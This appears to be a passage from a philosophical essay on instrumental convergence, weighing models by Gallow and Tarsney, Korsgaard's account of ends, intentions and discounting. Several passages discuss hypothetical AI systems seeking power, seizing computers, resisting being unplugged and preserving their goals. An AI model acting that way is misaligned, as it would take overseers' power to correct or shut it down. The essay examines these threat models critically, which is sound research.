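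He also argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do if they were shuffled. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone points out that he could also blackmail or murder her, there are now many more ways of shuffling his values that favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing did not give him values at random, and training does not give an AI system values at random either, so this seems right. But it doesn't show which values training does favour, and training that rewards finishing tasks could favour staying on for reasons unrelated to how many states there are.

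### Desires drawn at random

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat the desires of Sia, a superintelligent agent, as a random draw. Her desires give a score to each "world", a complete way that things could go. We have no reason to expect one world to score higher than another, scores above and below the average are equally likely, and we can't learn anything about one world's score from another's. Sia maximises expected utility. Since she can value any combination of features of a world, the model covers agents with many ends as well as agents with one.

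If Sia has two options, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, however complicated they are. With three or more, some options become more likely than others. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be close to the middle, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be the best option (or the worst). If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of an act has standard deviation

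σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is σ for a certain outcome and σ/2 for an even gamble over four. The effect may be modest. In one of his illustrations with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing one, a 33% chance of choosing another and a 29% chance of choosing the third.

Sia also tends to keep her current desires, and to make choices that leave her more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can accept only one, she takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine. If we know nothing about her tastes, the chance of that is one in ten, so she will probably wait.

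Gallow shows that this bias can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. Enhancing her own mind might even be less likely than the alternatives, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards. Even when Sia is biased towards an option, she may be unlikely to choose it. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

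One objection is that his model leaves out the choices that matter most for convergence, where an agent does something now to be more effective later. Although any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all of the best plans may still begin by acquiring money or improving a tool, because there may be many more good plans that start this way.

Gallow can accept part of this, since Sia already favours a first step that opens up more plans. The objection is stronger when the number of plans stays the same. Suppose the agent with 10 units can divide them in only three ways: evenly, or with three quarters going to one end or the other. If it invests first, it has 16 units and the same three ways to divide them. Sia has six plans to choose from, three of which start by investing, so she is 50% likely to invest. An agent with utility log X + log Y, or with any other positive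 weights on the two ends, will always invest, because each way of dividing the units then gives more to both ends.

The difference comes from assuming that the scores of different worlds are independent. If we learned that Sia loves a world with ten paperclips, we would be no better able to predict whether she would like one with eleven. Ordinary ends are different, since someone who wants ten of something usually wouldn't mind another. Gallow assumes independence because, if an agent's intelligence is no guide to its goals, we shouldn't build our own expectations about those goals into the model. But his result is then about agents whose desires have no pattern, and it seems unlikely that anyone would train such an agent. Patterns in an agent's desires can also work against convergence, as an aversion to stealing would.

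### When power does predict behaviour

Tarsney derives more convergence from weaker assumptions about what agents want. He also uses randomly generated goals, but doesn't assume that the values of outcomes are independent. He requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares the situations an agent could put itself in by the "lotteries" each makes available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

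In the simplest sense of power, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all of the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose it, because the extra lotteries might help and can't hurt. In a more demanding sense, a situation gives an agent more power if, whatever the agent was going to bring about, it can now shift the probabilities a little further towards any outcome it likes. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose this kind of power, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. An all-purpose resource such as money may come close to providing it.

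Tarsney uses this to support the idea that agents tend to prefer survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. This applies equally to agents with one end and agents with fifty, since a utility function can combine any number of ends.

He also defines versions of both senses that don't depend on which outcomes an agent can influence. Suppose we can relabel the outcomes so that one situation offers all the lotteries of another and more. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the situation with more lotteries, but not always more likely. The agent is more likely to choose it if the relabelled lotteries lie entirely inside the larger set, with room to improve in every direction.

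Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and these comparisons may not apply to them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving one in six for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first power and rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the second and raise the chance of that outcome, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. No ranking of the two powers predicts both choices.

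The same problem arises when a means conflicts with one of the agent's other ends. If "rich, having robbed a bank" and "rich, having robbed nobody" are different outcomes, then robbing a bank gives Thorstad access to some outcomes but permanently closes off others, so it no longer simply adds to what he could already achieve. The proofs still hold, but they don't apply to his choice. How much convergence we get therefore depends on whether our descriptions of outcomes include how the agent achieved them. Tarsney notes that if an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power itself, there is no situation in which we can be certain that it will take power. He adds that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an attraction to power is about as likely as an aversion, so there may still be a tendency towards power on balance.

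His results are most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any expected utility maximiser would want to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. In a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky and rules out a quiet life, we may be able to predict much less from convergence. In this model, how far we can predict an agent's behaviour depends on both its capability and the strength of whatever might stop it.

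### Does convergence depend on psychology?

People who work on AI safety sometimes say that convergence is a fact about which plans succeed and has nothing to do with AI psychology. On this view, the danger comes from the task, whoever carries it out, because a plan picked at random from all those that would complete some enormously ambitious project would very probably harm people along the way.

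The usual thesis of instrumental convergence is about most goals, whereas this claim is about most of the plans that achieve one goal. Both need assumptions about how an agent chooses. Suppose a dangerous plan has a 0.9 chance of success and the best safe plan has a 0.8 chance. Those figures may be facts about the world, but they don't determine which plan the agent chooses. If the agent values success at 10, the extra 0.1 chance is worth 1 to it. It will choose the dangerous plan if it cares about nothing else, and the safe one if it values avoiding the harm at more than 1. Even if every plan that could succeed were dangerous, the agent would carry one out only if it were willing to try.

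Picking plans at random doesn't avoid the problem, because real agents may choose plans in some other way. Still, counting plans could give a reasonable first guess. A shuffled pack of cards almost certainly won't end up in order, because so few arrangements are in order, though a skilled cheat could produce one. We would need to know whether training an AI system is more like shuffling the cards or arranging them deliberately. Strong selection for success might favour dangerous plans, but that is a claim about what training does to an agent, which is the sort of psychological assumption the argument was supposed to avoid.

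Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises a related doubt in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks predictions of power-seeking rest on the hidden assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's research has found the models to be much more psychologically complex, and he distrusts attempts to predict their behavior from first principles.

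Part of this objection seems mistaken as a criticism of convergence. An agent doesn't need a single goal to want more resources, as the example with log X + log Y shows, and agents with many goals may have more use for resources than agents with one. The claim about how models pursue their goals is more damaging. If a system doesn't choose actions by working out which would best serve its ends, we can't use the proofs about expected utility maximisers to predict what it will do.

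A possible reply is that convergence describes capable agents in general, whatever today's models are like. The same patterns appear in markets, biology and conflicts between people. A system that doesn't pursue power or resources in some form may not be capable enough to do the most ambitious things people want from it. And if someone built a capable system without these tendencies, someone else could probably build a more powerful one with them.

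The last step predicts which agents will win a competition, not what a particular agent will do because of its goals. It could be true even if most AI systems had no interest in power. But it would need evidence that the competition is severe enough, and that unscrupulous systems really do better once other people and systems respond to them. In many markets, a reputation for fair dealing is also an advantage.

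An agent can be capable of a task without pursuing it by any effective means. A coding agent might understand that controlling more computers would make its program more likely to get finished, yet just keep writing code. It might value the finished program but be unwilling to seize the computers, in which case it has weighed one end against another. Or training might have given it a habit of writing code when asked, without making it want the finished program as an end. Then knowing that more computers would help would give it no motive to seize them, so it would have no such desire to resist.

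## Whether holding to an end is more than wanting it

So far, an end has meant anything an agent wants for its own sake. Immanuel Kant's idea of willing an end is more demanding. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claimed that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within their control, insofar as reason has decisive influence on their actions. He thought this followed simply from what it is to will an end. A man who says he is going to learn the piano but won't go near one may still want to learn it, but he has not really decided to.

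The clause about reason allows that people might will an end but fail to will the means if reason doesn't have decisive influence on them. On a stricter reading of Kant, willing an end just means willing to do whatever it takes, so a person who doesn't will the means never willed the end. On both readings, the dieter's wish to be thinner isn't enough to show that she wills that end.

### Korsgaard's argument

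Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), asks why anyone ought to follow the instrumental principle, which tells us to take the means to our ends. Most philosophers find this too obvious to explain, and argue only about whether reason also requires morality or prudence. She thinks rationalists can't explain how the principle could motivate us, and empiricists in Hume's tradition can't explain how it could guide us.

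Her case against the empiricists is probably the best philosophical support for the resistance account, though she wasn't writing about instrumental convergence. Her argument starts from the fact that people sometimes have an end, know what it requires, and don't do it. Fear, exhaustion or depression can stop them. One of her examples is Howard, who needs medical treatment and would get it if he weren't afraid of needles.

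Howard already knows what the injections are for, so if he is irrational, more information won't make him rational. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, imagines a woman whose problem is a factual mistake. She adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. Mixing the drink makes sense given what she believes, and she only needs to be told what is in the glass.

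Suppose that an agent's end is whatever it most wants at the moment, and that it always does what it thinks will achieve that. Then Howard can't fail to take the means to his end. When the needle comes out, he most wants to get away from it, so getting away is his end, and he achieves it by leaving the clinic. Similarly, an addict who takes heroin has taken the means to what he most wanted. Apart from mistakes like the one with the vinegar, everything anyone does serves the end they had at the time.

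Korsgaard objects that a principle nobody could violate isn't a rational principle but a description of how certain beliefs affect people. Suppose you tell a friend that she ought to see a dentist about her tooth. On the view Korsgaard rejects, you are only predicting that she would be motivated to go if she understood what a visit would do for her. But you were trying to give advice, and it may have been right even if she understands this and stays at home, contrary to the prediction.

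So having an end must be more than wanting it most. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) quotes Korsgaard's claim that people who will an end must stick to it when other desires distract them or their weaknesses tempt them to give up. If Howard has this sort of commitment to living a long life, leaving the clinic violates it, even though he most wants to leave.

She then makes a further claim that the resistance account doesn't need. She thinks that to stay committed, Howard needs a better reason than having wanted a long life yesterday. He must see a long life as an end he has reason to pursue. In the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she writes that the instrumental principle therefore "cannot stand alone", because nothing requires us to take the means to any end unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends.

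### Norms and causes

Even if Korsgaard is right about what makes Howard irrational, she hasn't shown what causes agents to pursue means, which is what the resistance account is about. Similarly, people sometimes get long division wrong, and perhaps a rule of arithmetic that nobody could break would not be a rule, but it doesn't follow that people who get the right answer have resisted a temptation to get it wrong.

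The two might be connected by the view, held by Korsgaard and many other philosophers, that practical reasons must be capable of motivating us. So if Howard ought to have the injections even while he is frightened, something must be capable of moving him to have them. This seems to show that a rational agent has some capacity to act well when afraid. But the capacity might consist of other desires. Howard might think of his children and find that he wants to live more than he wants to leave. Or he might have a general desire to do what he ought to do. Wallace notes that some philosophers posit such a desire to explain rational agency using only beliefs and desires. To establish the resistance account, we would need a reason to think that desires like these couldn't provide the capacity.

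The norm is also a poor basis for predicting what people will do, because there are two ways to comply with it. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper that defends Kant, describes someone who wants to lose weight and either comes to want the means or abandons the end. A dieter who eats the cake and gives up on losing weight is consistent again. We could predict that she will eat less only if we also knew that she would keep the end, and the instrumental principle doesn't require her to keep it.

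Philosophers disagree about whether the norm exists. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2023) defends the Humean side against those who say that instrumental reasoning presupposes a norm independent of desire. He sets two conditions for such a norm: it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible to violate it. "Take the means to whatever you are now most motivated to achieve" sounds reasonable, but if we always do what we are most motivated to do, we could break it only by mistake. "Take the means to everything you want" is easy to break, but nobody has time to comply with it. Finlay thinks every version, including Korsgaard's, fails one of the two conditions.

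Other philosophers are less sceptical. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, addresses the charge that a Humean can offer only trivial norms. As his title suggests, he thinks instrumental rationality can be normative without a deeper ground. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* says that most people who believe in requirements of coherence count an instrumental principle among them, but argues that this principle has special problems. Even if the sceptics were right, we would still need to explain why frightened patients sometimes stay for their injections and sometimes leave.

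### Fear, exhaustion and standing desires

A Humean can say that Howard's fear is one more desire. Suppose his desire for a long life has a strength of 10, and the treatment would raise his chance of one from 0.3 to 0.8. His motivation to have the treatment is then 10 × 0.5, or 5. If his aversion to needles has a strength of 6, he leaves. As with the agent that skipped its backup, motivation did transfer from the end to the means, but he had a stronger motive to do something else.

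Korsgaard recognises that one could describe Howard this way. She says that if prudence isn't a rational requirement, then fear has determined which end he prefers, and nothing about the case is irrational. She considers that a drawback of the view. It isn't obviously a drawback for predicting Howard's behaviour, though, since we can work out from the numbers what he will do whether or not we call it irrational.

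Exhaustion and depression are different, because there may be no competing desire. A depressed person might want to see her friends and know that she only has to pick up the phone, yet feel no pull towards doing so, even though nothing else tempts her. A Humean can say that her condition weakens her desire, or keeps it from combining with her belief. Either explanation would be a problem for a simple transfer account, but neither supports the resistance account, because she has no competing desire to resist.

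Some exhausted people do have a competing desire to rest. Raising the stakes may distinguish them from those who don't. A tired man who won't get up to wash the dishes will get up quickly if the kitchen is on fire, which suggests that he could have washed them and was weighing the effort against the result. If someone can't get moving however much is at stake, and wants nothing else instead, the problem probably lies between the motive and the action. Korsgaard's argument groups these people with Howard because all of them fail to take the means to their ends, but an account of what causes their behaviour has to separate them.

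The best Humean reply is to deny that an agent's end is whatever it most wants at the moment. Howard wants to live a long life when he is asleep, at work or running out of the clinic. This is a standing desire, which he has even when it isn't affecting what he does. If that is his end, he can fail to take the means to it, and we don't need to add a commitment to explain how. Korsgaard's argument works against people who identify ends with the strongest present desire, but a Humean doesn't have to.

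Korsgaard could answer that Howard's horror of needles is also a standing desire, one he had last year and will have next year. We would then need a reason to say that he failed to act on his desire to live, rather than that he succeeded in avoiding needles. We could say that he *really* wants to live, but in her lecture on egoism Korsgaard calls a similar idea "not only false but hilarious". The addict obviously wants the heroin, and anyone who says he doesn't "really" want it is relying on a view about what he should want.

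A more promising option is to appeal to how much Howard usually wants each thing. Perhaps his aversion to needles is normally 2, and rises to 6 only when he sees one. By his usual standards he should stay, since 5 is more than 2. Korsgaard would point out that this, too, goes beyond the instrumental principle, which requires us to take the means to our ends but doesn't settle which end to prefer when they conflict. On her view, the strength of a desire doesn't determine how the agent ought to rank it, because maximizing overall satisfaction may require suppressing a very strong desire. If someone follows his usual ranking when a desire has temporarily tripled in strength, his desires at that moment don't explain what he does.

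I think her argument comes closest to supporting a causal claim here. An observer can use Howard's usual ranking to judge that he has failed. But for Howard to stay in the chair, the ranking must somehow affect what he does while the fear is at 6, because comparing the present strengths of his desires would make him leave. A Humean can say that the ranking works through another desire, such as the wish not to be a coward, or by directing his attention away from the needle. That may be true, but then wanting a long life and knowing the means weren't enough to keep him there.

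### Commitment without approval

Suppose Howard does need some kind of commitment. Korsgaard thinks he must also regard what he is committed to as justified. Wallace agrees with her that rational agents have a power to choose that goes beyond their desires and beliefs, but he doesn't think they have to approve of what they choose. In one of his examples, a man in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think this is good, but it is still his plan, and he can fail to carry it out, for example by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen.

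Wallace uses Korsgaard's own test against her. She complained that the empiricists had made it impossible to violate the instrumental principle. But if choosing an action means accepting a principle that favours it, it is hard to see how anyone could choose what they judge to be worse, as people often seem to do. Korsgaard says they make an exception of the moment or the case. Wallace replies that either they think the exception is permissible, so they aren't acting against their judgment, or they are knowingly violating a principle they accept, so their choice didn't consist in accepting a principle that favours what they chose.

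Wallace also describes people who persist with a plan they don't approve of. A man who thinks he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum may drive to a shop, find it closed, drive to a second, find it has sold out, and keep going. People flip through television channels long after they have realised that nothing worth watching is on. Wallace calls this "volitional inertia". He thinks procrastinators often show great skill in avoiding a task they believe they should be doing. So whatever makes people persist can serve ends they think are bad.

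But the obstacles these people face are external. Wallace admits that it is harder to imagine someone persisting with a plan he doesn't believe in when the obstacle is boredom or distraction. If the man burning the books becomes interested in a football game on television, he will almost certainly stop. Wallace thinks this is because only intense anger made burning the books attractive, and the man's anger has faded by the time he is interested in the game.

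This concession lets Korsgaard say that commitments we don't endorse are weak in just the situations where she thought we needed commitment. It also lets a Humean say that the man drove on to the next shop because he still wanted rum, and stopped burning the books because he no longer wanted to. To show that a commitment does something that a desire doesn't, we would need a case where the commitment keeps someone going after the desire has weakened. The bored television viewer may be an example, though he could also be acting out of habit.

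### Intentions

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) influenced Wallace's discussion, takes a middle position. He thinks intentions are states of mind distinct from desires but don't have to involve accepting a moral or rational law. They are more like parts of a plan.

Intentions differ from desires. I can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at the office without being confused, but I can't intend to do both without being confused. Once I intend to go to the beach, I have settled what to do on Saturday and can work out how to get there. I will also stop considering options that don't fit, such as lending someone my car, and I won't reconsider the trip unless something significant comes up, like a storm.

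According to Bratman, we have intentions because we have limited time to think and need to coordinate with other people and with our later selves. An agent with unlimited time and stable preferences could work out what to do afresh at each moment and would reach the same answer unless it learned something new. We can't do that, so it helps to decide in advance and not reconsider most of those decisions.

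An agent can hold to an end by rarely reconsidering it, which doesn't require overpowering competing desires. Suppose a project takes five steps, and at each step there is a 20% chance that some distraction is briefly more attractive than continuing. An agent that weighs its options again at every step, and never returns once it has left, will finish about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it instead forms an intention at the start and reconsiders at only a quarter of the steps, chosen at random, its chance of leaving falls to 5% at each step, and it finishes about 77% of the time. The distractions are as strong as before, but the agent usually doesn't weigh them against continuing. Richard Holton later gave a special role to resolutions, which are intentions that people form in order to withstand desires they expect to have.

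However, an agent that doesn't reconsider its plan will sometimes continue when it should have stopped. If the second step reveals that the project is pointless, the agent will complete the remaining three anyway. Bratman's theory therefore needs an account of when reconsideration is reasonable, and a good planner has to notice when something important has changed without constantly checking whether it has.

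This gives the resistance account some support, because the intention affects what the agent does in a way that the present strengths of its desires don't. But the intention doesn't require much of what we usually call willpower, since even a computer program can make a plan and recompute it only when a sensor reading changes by more than some amount. A Humean may also say that an intention is itself a kind of desire, perhaps together with a belief about what one is going to do. If so, it is an unusual desire, since it helps determine whether the agent compares its other desires at all.

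### Does an agent that follows its strongest desire have ends?

Omohundro's chess robot always does whatever it thinks will best serve its chess, so it can't knowingly fail to take the means to its end. By Korsgaard's standard, it therefore isn't following the instrumental principle, and we might conclude that it has no ends, only a mechanism that drives its behavior. In more recent work, Korsgaard holds that conforming to the instrumental principle is part of what it is to act, and someone could argue from this that the robot isn't an agent either. But the robot would try to stop you from unplugging it whether or not we called it an agent, so refusing to do so would only reduce the number of things the convergence thesis applies to.

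Her argument is a stronger objection to the claim that final goals give agents *reason* to pursue the same means. If we are required to take the means to an end only when we have reason to adopt the end, then a superintelligence that only wants paperclips may have no reason to acquire steel. The same problem would arise for many of the agents that the convergence thesis is supposed to cover. But such a system might acquire the steel anyway, and as skilfully as the procrastinators Wallace describes. The prediction about behaviour requires that the end move the agent, whether or not the agent has reason to pursue it.

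How long the end lasts also matters. Imagine an agent that wants one thing each hour, cares only about getting it within the hour, and then wants something else. It may look for a pencil at nine because it wants to finish a crossword, and for its shoes at ten because it wants to be outside. Having money next week would help with nearly everything it will want then, but nothing it wants now gives it a motive to earn any. It won't save, and it will protect itself only against things that might stop it before the hour is over.

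In a blog post written from a Korsgaardian point of view, Pat Smith (2005) distinguishes between an agent that bounces from one desire to another and an agent that has adopted a rule of following its strongest desire. The agent with the rule has a principle it could break. But if it never breaks the rule and its desires change every hour, it will save no more money than the agent without the rule. Either agent would have a motive to save if it wanted the same thing all year.

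The convergence thesis needs ends that keep influencing the agent until the means have worked, but they don't have to be ends in Korsgaard's sense. The chess robot has such an end without any commitment, because its one goal never changes and nothing competes with it. Howard's desire to live a long life also lasts for years, but his fear triples when the needle comes out, and the treatment works only if he stays in the chair.

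## When preferences change before the end is reached

Howard's fear grew because he saw a needle. A preference can also change just because a reward has come closer, even if the agent has learned nothing new. This matters for instrumental convergence because the benefits of convergent means tend to come late. Saving money or building a better tool requires giving something up now for a later benefit, so the agent has to keep preferring that benefit while nearer ones are available.

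### Why the nearer reward starts to win

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 on day 10, or turn it down and get a reward of 10 on day 13. The agent cares less about a reward the further off it is. On one common model of this, hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

A / (1 + D)

On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the larger is worth 10/14, or about 0.71, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is available at once and worth 5, while the larger is still three days away and worth 2.5, so the agent takes the smaller one. Its preference flipped on day 8, when each reward was worth about 1.67. A change in preference caused only by one option drawing near is called a preference reversal.

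The reversal happens because a day's delay matters much more when the reward is close. Moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, but moving it from ten days away to eleven reduces its value by only about 8%. Exponential discounting reduces the value by the same proportion for every day of delay. The last two columns show the values if the agent multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each day.

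| Day | Hyperbolic: 5 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 10 on day 13 | Exponential: 5 on day 10 | Exponential: 10 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.74 | 2.54 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.05 | 5.90 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.29 |

With a fixed exponential discount, the larger reward is always worth about 1.46 times as much as the smaller one, so the agent waits and has no reversal of this kind to resist.

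The exponential agent might still be very short-sighted. If it multiplied by 0.7 a day instead of 0.9, the larger reward would be worth only 3.43 on day 10, and the agent would take the smaller reward of 5. But it would have planned to do that from the start. Willpower wouldn't help it save, because it has no plan to save. The hyperbolic agent does have such a plan and abandons it on day 8.

So whether a long plan needs protection from the agent's later preferences depends partly on how the agent discounts, and an agent can have ends without discounting hyperbolically. A programmer can give a planning program an exponential discount or none. But that removes only the reversals caused by time. An exponential discounter whose fear of needles tripled whenever it saw one would have the same trouble as Howard.

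### Binding, bargaining and resolving

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent prefers the larger reward by about 0.26. If it can foresee the reversal, it will give up anything worth less than that to put the smaller reward out of reach. People do this when they put savings in an account that charges for early withdrawals, and Ulysses did it when he told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

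Binding oneself in advance is a means like any other. The agent is motivated to do it because it wants the larger reward and believes that it will take the smaller one unless something stops it. This requires foresight, but the agent doesn't have to resist any desire if it acts before day 8. After that, it prefers the smaller reward and has no reason to bind itself. The method also needs a suitable device, which may be too rigid, as when someone locks up her savings and then can't use them to repair a leaking roof.

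The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose books include *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains willpower as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. If I give in today, I have less reason to expect I will hold out tomorrow, so today's choice puts a whole series of later rewards at stake.

Suppose the agent chooses every day between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 in three days. If it considers today's choice alone, it takes the 5. But if it believes that it will repeat today's choice on each of the next fourteen days, it compares the total present value of all fifteen choices. That total is 16.59 if it always takes the smaller reward and 16.62 if it always waits, so it waits. If it expected today's choice to determine its choices on only the next thirteen days, it would take the 5.

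In this example the agent acts on its strongest present motive throughout, and only its belief about what depends on today's choice changes. If Ainslie is right, a defender of the transfer account can explain much of what looks like willpower without adding a separate capacity. But this sort of willpower is fragile. After one lapse, the agent may reasonably expect more, so it has less to lose by lapsing again. And if the agent were sure that an exception today would not affect its later choices, it would make the exception.

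Richard Holton puts more weight on resolutions made in advance. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he points out that temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. A woman who has resolved to give up smoking may come to think, at a party, that one cigarette would do no harm. Her resolution helps by keeping her from reconsidering, because if she did, she would probably decide to smoke, for reasons that would seem good to her.

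Holton's remedy is close to the opposite of Ainslie's. Ainslie's agent recalculates and gets a better answer because it includes the later choices, whereas Holton's agent is better off not recalculating. A hyperbolic agent that resolved on day 0 to wait for the 10 will get it if it never compares 5 with 2.5 on day 10. Bratman's planners also avoid reconsidering, but mainly to save time and coordinate, while a resolution is meant to withstand particular desires. Not reopening the question may take some effort, or it may be easy.

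In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review research on why people become so attached to the goals they have chosen. This attachment can look like a bias, as when someone continues with a project because of what they have already spent on it. The researchers suggest that it also saves mental effort, protects a goal from interference, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate or tangible reward. This last benefit seems the most relevant to long plans, since our agent receives nothing for the first twelve days. A machine may not need the same help, because a program with plenty of computing power and a fixed goal could keep working without encouragement along the way.

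### Is it rational to resist?

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a coffee break. At the start, she most wants to watch one episode of a TV show, and would rather watch none than two, because two would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode, she prefers to watch another. After the second, she wishes she had stopped at one.

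Decision theorists call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. A sophisticated viewer foresees that one episode will lead to two, so she watches none. Yet before the break, during it and afterwards, she prefers one episode to none. Skipping the show is a way of binding herself, but she misses an episode that she could have watched on its own if she had been able to stop.

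Resisting the second episode would leave the agent better off by her own standards. Thoma examines two well-known arguments that resisting would be rational, and thinks both fail if we judge an action by how well it serves the agent's preferences at the time.

David Gauthier argued that we should assess an agent's whole way of deliberating rather than its actions one at a time. In an example from Hume, two farmers would each benefit from help with the harvest, and one farmer's field ripens first. If that farmer always does what he most prefers, he won't help his neighbour in return, so his neighbour won't help him to begin with. He does better if he is the kind of person who keeps his word. Similarly, the viewer does better if she keeps her resolutions.

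Thoma replies that the farmers want the same things throughout, so we can use their preferences to say which way of deliberating is best for them. The viewer's preferences change, and after the first episode she would most like to deliberate in a way that lets her watch two. Gauthier also noted that someone tempted today may still prefer not to give in to similar temptations in the future. But she could adopt a rule that makes an exception for today, and doing so would not be instrumentally irrational.

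Edward McClennen argued that resisting benefits the viewer at every stage, because she always prefers one episode to none. We might then think of her earlier and later selves as cooperating. Thoma doubts the comparison. If the selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who takes a break from his harvest and returns to find that his neighbour has finished it for him and now expects help. If they are one person, she has changed her mind, and resisting would be as pointless as insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

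These objections count against Ainslie only if we read him as trying to show that willpower is rational. He could be right that people resist temptation because they fear setting a precedent, even if a perfectly consistent person could make an exception today.

Thoma thinks preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about, so she doesn't conclude that giving in is rational. If the viewer's underlying desires haven't changed, and on the whole they favour getting back to work, then stopping serves them best and needs no special argument. The remaining problem is how she can be motivated to stop. But sometimes the temporary preference is the accurate one. A woman who decided before labour not to have an epidural may be right to change her mind and ask for one.

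Her argument is about what is rational, but it also affects what we should predict. In models such as Tarsney's, an agent always does what it most prefers at the time. If such an agent's preferences reversed, it could give in or bind itself beforehand, but it would never resist. It might not even start, because an agent that expects to waste its savings may see little point in saving. It would then pass up a convergent means long before it was tempted. Someone watching it would see no struggle and might conclude that it didn't value the end.

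### A simulation of will

Some agents might do better by paying less attention to what they currently prefer. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, define "will" as a mechanism that keeps an agent pursuing a goal while ignoring local changes in costs and benefits. Once an agent with will has a target, it takes whichever action it expects to bring it closest, without reconsidering whether the target is still worth pursuing.

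They tested this in a version of the stag hunt, a game in which players can catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. In the standard setting, twenty agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid containing three stags and twenty hares, and each agent could make only one catch per episode. Agents without will watched the others, estimated what each was hunting, and simulated futures to choose the best target at every step.

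Persistence was a disadvantage when two agents were enough to catch a stag, because agents that kept recalculating could easily do that. When a stag took five or six agents, groups with more members committed to hunting stags did better. When it took seven or more, a few committed agents made no difference, and the group needed more of them. In populations that Huang and colleagues optimised for group payoff, however, the strongest-willed agents usually received lower payoffs than the weakest-willed.

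In another experiment, the agents picked their own targets, and it took four of them to catch a stag. Huang and colleagues varied how often the agents reconsidered. The table gives the average group payoff, scaled so that different settings can be compared, for agents that reconsidered at regular intervals and for agents that planned just once.

| When the agents chose a target | Stag reward of 10 | Stag reward of 50 |
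|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At half of the steps | 0.577 | 0.700 |
| At a fifth of the steps | 0.521 | 0.687 |
| At a tenth of the steps | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Agents that planned once and never reconsidered did better than agents that reconsidered at every step when the reward was high, but worse when it was low. Even with the high reward, reconsidering less often didn't always help, since agents that reconsidered at a fifth of the steps did slightly worse than those that reconsidered at every step.

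Huang and colleagues think the constant planners overreacted to noise and gave up on joint hunts too early, while the committed agents were easier for others to predict. This supports the idea that refusing to reconsider can help, but it is weaker evidence for the resistance account. The rewards stayed the same throughout each episode, while the agents' estimates of their chances changed. An agent that has stopped evaluating hares isn't tempted by them, so it has nothing to resist. The benefit also came from coordinating with other agents, and a lone agent saving for next year would gain nothing from being predictable to others.

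### Keeping the end itself

The viewer always wants to get her work done, but for a while she wants the second episode more. An agent can also lose an end altogether, and then patience won't help it achieve that end. This is why goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, appears on lists of convergent means, including the one in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Gallow finds a bias towards keeping desires even when they are drawn at random.

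Goal preservation is the convergent means most like resisting a competing desire, because both keep the agent acting on the same end. But an agent that protects its goal acts before the goal changes, when it may not yet have a competing desire to resist. After the change, it may no longer have the original goal.

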